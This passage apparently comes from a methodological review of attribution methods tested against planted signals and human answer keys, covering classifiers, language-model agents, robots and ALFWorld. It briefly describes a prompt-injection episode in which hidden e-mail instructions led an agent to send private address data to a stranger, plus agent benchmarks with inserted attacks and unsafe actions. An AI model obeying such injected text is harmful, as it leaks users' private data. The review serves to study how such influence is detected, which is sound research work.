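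| Explanation | Not told, normal | Not told, spurious | Told, normal | Told, spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (predictions only) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had been told about the signals and saw TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. People who had not been told gave it a median rating one point below the normal classifier's when they saw SmoothGrad or TCAV, and the same median rating when they saw only predictions. The explanations seem to have made them hesitate, but not reject the classifier. The result was more favourable for hint pixels in *Breakout*, which most students named after seeing the saliency maps. However, those students watched videos in which the hints were always on screen, so they didn't have to find an input that revealed them.

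A planted test can include this difficulty. One person plants a cue in some of the agents and leaves the rest alone. A second person, who doesn't know which agents are which, uses the attributions to name the cue or report that there isn't one. The pass rate then reflects how well the person reads the attributions as well as how good the method is, and the agents without a planted cue show how often people find cues that aren't there.

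### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied that explanations may contain the evidence even if people miss it. They also criticised the similarity measures. On a toy task with a planted stripe, perfect maps scored 1.000 for similarity to the correct answer, and maps of pure noise scored 0.965.

Their alternative replaces the person with a classifier. For each planted artefact, they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that didn't. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested whether it could identify from a single explanation if one of the remaining 60 networks relied on the artefact. Guessing would be right half the time. The table shows the classifier's accuracy on two datasets of simple shapes for integrated gradients and for influential training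 examples.

| Artefact | Integrated gradients, dSprites | Influential examples, dSprites | Integrated gradients, 3dshapes | Influential examples, 3dshapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| Stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.70 |

On 3dshapes, the classifier used the maps to tell the two groups of networks apart almost perfectly, even for images that had no artefact and came from classes unrelated to it. A person sees nothing suspicious in the maps for those images, but the maps clearly contain information that separates the two groups.

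That information may not be about reliance. The two groups of networks were trained on different images, and the classifier could have learned to detect any trace this left in the maps. It also learned from 140 networks with known answers for the same artefact it was tested on, so the artefact was unknown only to a human observer. Someone who has a single agent and no particular artefact in mind would not have such a set of networks. Training the classifier on networks with squares and testing it on networks with stripes would be a fairer test of whether it can detect unknown signals.

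Influential examples did better than integrated gradients on dSprites but much worse on 3dshapes, although both datasets consist of computer-drawn shapes with the same three artefacts. If the ranking of methods can reverse between two synthetic datasets this similar, it could easily reverse between a synthetic corpus and real data.

### Sentences and tool results, judged by people

A language-model agent reads a growing record before each action. The record contains the user's request, the agent's reasoning, notes from earlier sessions and the results of tools such as an e-mail reader. An attribution method scores these components, or the sentences in them, as features.

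Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, score components by revealing them in the order in which they occurred and recording the change in the log-probability of the agent's final action a:

gᵢ = log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ) − log p(a | C₁, …, Cᵢ₋₁)

A Shapley value would average such gains over all orders. Using only the chronological order avoids records in which a tool's answer comes before the question, but it affects how credit is divided. If an e-mail and a later calendar entry both give the time of a meeting, and either is enough, the e-mail gets all the credit. If the agent needs both of two facts, the later one tends to get most of the credit.

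Within an important component, they score each sentence s by adding two quantities, where C is the record up to that point:

Drop(s) = log p(a | C) − log p(a | C without s)

Hold(s) = log p(a | s) − log p(a | C)

The log p(a | C) terms cancel, so the sum compares the action's probability given the sentence alone with its probability given everything else. This helps when sentences are redundant, which makes ablation scores misleading. If two sentences are each enough to produce the action, both have combined scores near zero. An irrelevant sentence has a strongly negative score because the action is improbable given that sentence alone.

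The test used eight episodes. In one, a user asked an agent to read an e-mail, the e-mail contained hidden instructions, and the agent sent private address data to a stranger. The method scored the e-mail highest and, within it, the hidden instructions. Five people marked the sentences they thought had contributed most to each action, and the answer key kept only those that all five had marked. The combined score ranked one of these sentences first in 94% of cases, compared with 81% for removing one sentence at a time. These percentages match 15 and 13 cases out of 16, so the difference may be only two cases.

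A more serious problem is that the answer key records what people judged important, like a radiologist's marks on an X-ray. Keeping only unanimous choices makes it a more reliable record of opinion but removes any influence that was not obvious to everyone. Deleting the injected instructions and rerunning the agent would have been a better check in the e-mail case.

*Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger collection of judged answers, with more than 1,300 episodes from existing tests of agents. The episodes cover ordinary actions, unsafe actions and refusals. A language model helped label each episode, and people reviewed the labels. Every episode has exactly one "primary" component, described as the root cause, and some unsafe actions also have a chain of contributing components.

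The labels let researchers compare methods on long episodes, but they are based on judgment rather than planted signals. Requiring a single root cause also forces an arbitrary choice when either of two components would have been enough to cause the action. Some episodes contain attacks inserted by the original test designers, so their labels could be tested directly with little extra work. If removing the inserted text stops the unsafe action in repeated runs, that provides measured evidence that the agent relied on the text.

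Long records raise a further problem because agents copy information forward. Suppose a tool result gives a meeting time of noon, and the agent repeats this in its reasoning before booking a taxi. Deleting the tool result from the finished record leaves the agent's note in place, so the booking remains just as probable and the tool result gets no credit. Deleting the tool result and letting the agent continue from that point would probably produce a different booking. Both measurements are correct, but only the second measures the tool result's effect on the whole episode. A test with planted signals has to specify which measurement the scores should match.

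### Influence that passes through blank spaces

In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) give a reason to distrust human answer keys for text. They asked two language models to judge ethical dilemmas, with or without a suggestion that the author was in the wrong. The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for a Gemma model and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a DeepSeek model. The Gemma model acknowledged the suggestion in at least 4 of 500 responses and the DeepSeek model in 113.

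To find where the suggestion acted, they kept each response fixed and trained a small module to edit the model's activations at every token, so that the model's predictions with one prompt matched those with the other. They used integrated gradients to score how much each edit contributed to the match. They measured the reference answer by removing one edit at a time and rerunning the later layers.

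| Ranking of edits | Gemma | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Size of the edit | 0.36 | 0.53 |

The numbers are median rank correlations with the measured effects. Integrated gradients beat the trivial baseline on both models, though the baseline came fairly close on the DeepSeek model. Each correlation uses only ten edits, the five with the highest scores and five chosen at random. Including the top five probably makes the correlation higher than ten random edits would.

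In the Gemma model, many of the highest scores went to indentation and line breaks, and in both models words from the question also ranked high. Im and colleagues tested these positions by transplanting activations in the original models, and report that they carried a substantial part of the suggestion's influence. Few annotators would mark a line break as a reason for a moral judgement, so a method that correctly credited one would have been marked wrong under an answer key like the one for the eight agent episodes.

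The scores apply to edits made by the trained module, not to words in the prompt. The module also reproduces the suggestion's effect imperfectly, capturing only 47.8% of the difference in predictions for the DeepSeek model. The correlations therefore support using integrated gradients to rank edits inside these two models, but they don't show that the method would find the suggestion if nobody knew it was there.

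### Robots with imposed faults

For a robot that acts on camera images, an experimenter can impose a fault such as fog and measure how often the robot then fails. Sobolewski, Parashar and colleagues (2026), in *What Would Removing This Corruption Change?*, did this with two networks, OpenVLA and π0.5, that turn images and written instructions into movements. They used six faults (changed lighting, table, camera angle, added objects, blur and fog) alone and in combination, with 2,500 simulated episodes for each network. The score of fault k is the fall in the probability of failure if that fault alone were removed:

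Δₖ = r(all faults present) − r(all except k)

This is ablation applied to outcomes, and like other ablations, it handles redundant causes poorly. OpenVLA failed in 96% of episodes with a changed camera angle and 84% with blur. If it almost always fails when both are present, removing only one helps little, even though removing both might restore its ordinary performance. Consistent with this, the estimated benefit of removing both faults was much larger than the sum of the separate benefits for several pairs.

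Measuring Δₖ directly requires many reruns, so Sobolewski and colleagues trained a model to estimate it from the current image and instruction. They compared its estimates with failure rates measured in the simulator. When several faults were present, the average error was 0.10 for OpenVLA and 0.06 for π0.5. Three general-purpose vision-language models, asked to assign responsibility for the failures, had errors of 0.24 to 0.31 for both agents.

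The faults were planted, but the design did not set how much harm each fault would do, so their effects had to be measured by intervention. With 100 episodes for each combination, the difference between two failure rates near one half has a standard error of about 0.07, so much of the remaining error could be noise in these measurements. The comparison also has the same weakness as the classifier that read attribution maps, because the new model was trained on labelled episodes with these six faults and has a separate slot for each. It could not assign a failure to a seventh fault, such as a worn gripper.

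### Which step decided the outcome

In long episodes, people often want to know which of the agent's own actions led to success or failure. *Credit Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, 2026) examined this in ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Zhang again measured the reference answer by intervention. He or she restored the game to the point before an action, took either the original action or one of four alternatives, and let the same language model finish the episode. The original action's score is its success rate minus the average success rate of the four alternatives.

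Zhang measured these scores twice with independent random numbers, using 172 actions and 27,520 continuations in total. With 16 continuations for each action and alternative, the two sets of scores had a linear correlation of 0.74 but a rank correlation of only 0.33 (95% interval 0.13 to 0.52). The ranking was somewhat more consistent within single episodes, but ties left many of those correlations undefined. Only three of the 172 effects were clearly different from zero. This is unsurprising because a score based on 16 continuations per option has a standard error of about 0.14 when success and failure are about equally likely.

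A noisy reference makes every attribution method look worse. A judge model that rated each step had a median rank correlation of 0.11 with a reference that used only three continuations per option. By the usual correction for measurement error, even the true effects would have a linear correlation of only about 0.5 with such a reference, if those steps were like the 172. The judge's low score is therefore partly due to noise in the reference. The result still isn't good evidence for the judge, because its scores weren't clearly better than the same scores shuffled.

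Zhang also tested whether scores help to repair failures. In 30 failed episodes, Zhang used a score to choose which step to change and a first set of replays to choose the best of the four alternative actions at that step. Changing the step where the model had been least confident raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points compared with replaying the original action there. Compared with changing a randomly chosen step in the same way, the gain was 3.3 points, with an interval from −2.1 to 13.3. The random baseline shows that much of the 8.5-point gain may have come from trying a better action, rather than from using the score to find the decisive step.

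A planted version of this test would have a noise-free reference. The game could hide a key in one of five drawers at random, name the drawer in a note, and allow one attempt. An agent that hasn't read the note can't have a long-run success rate above 20%, so a higher rate proves that it uses the note. If finding the key guarantees success, opening the right drawer scores exactly 1 against the other four. The experimenter could make the key matter less, for example by letting some episodes succeed without it, and see how small an effect the replays and the attribution methods can still detect.
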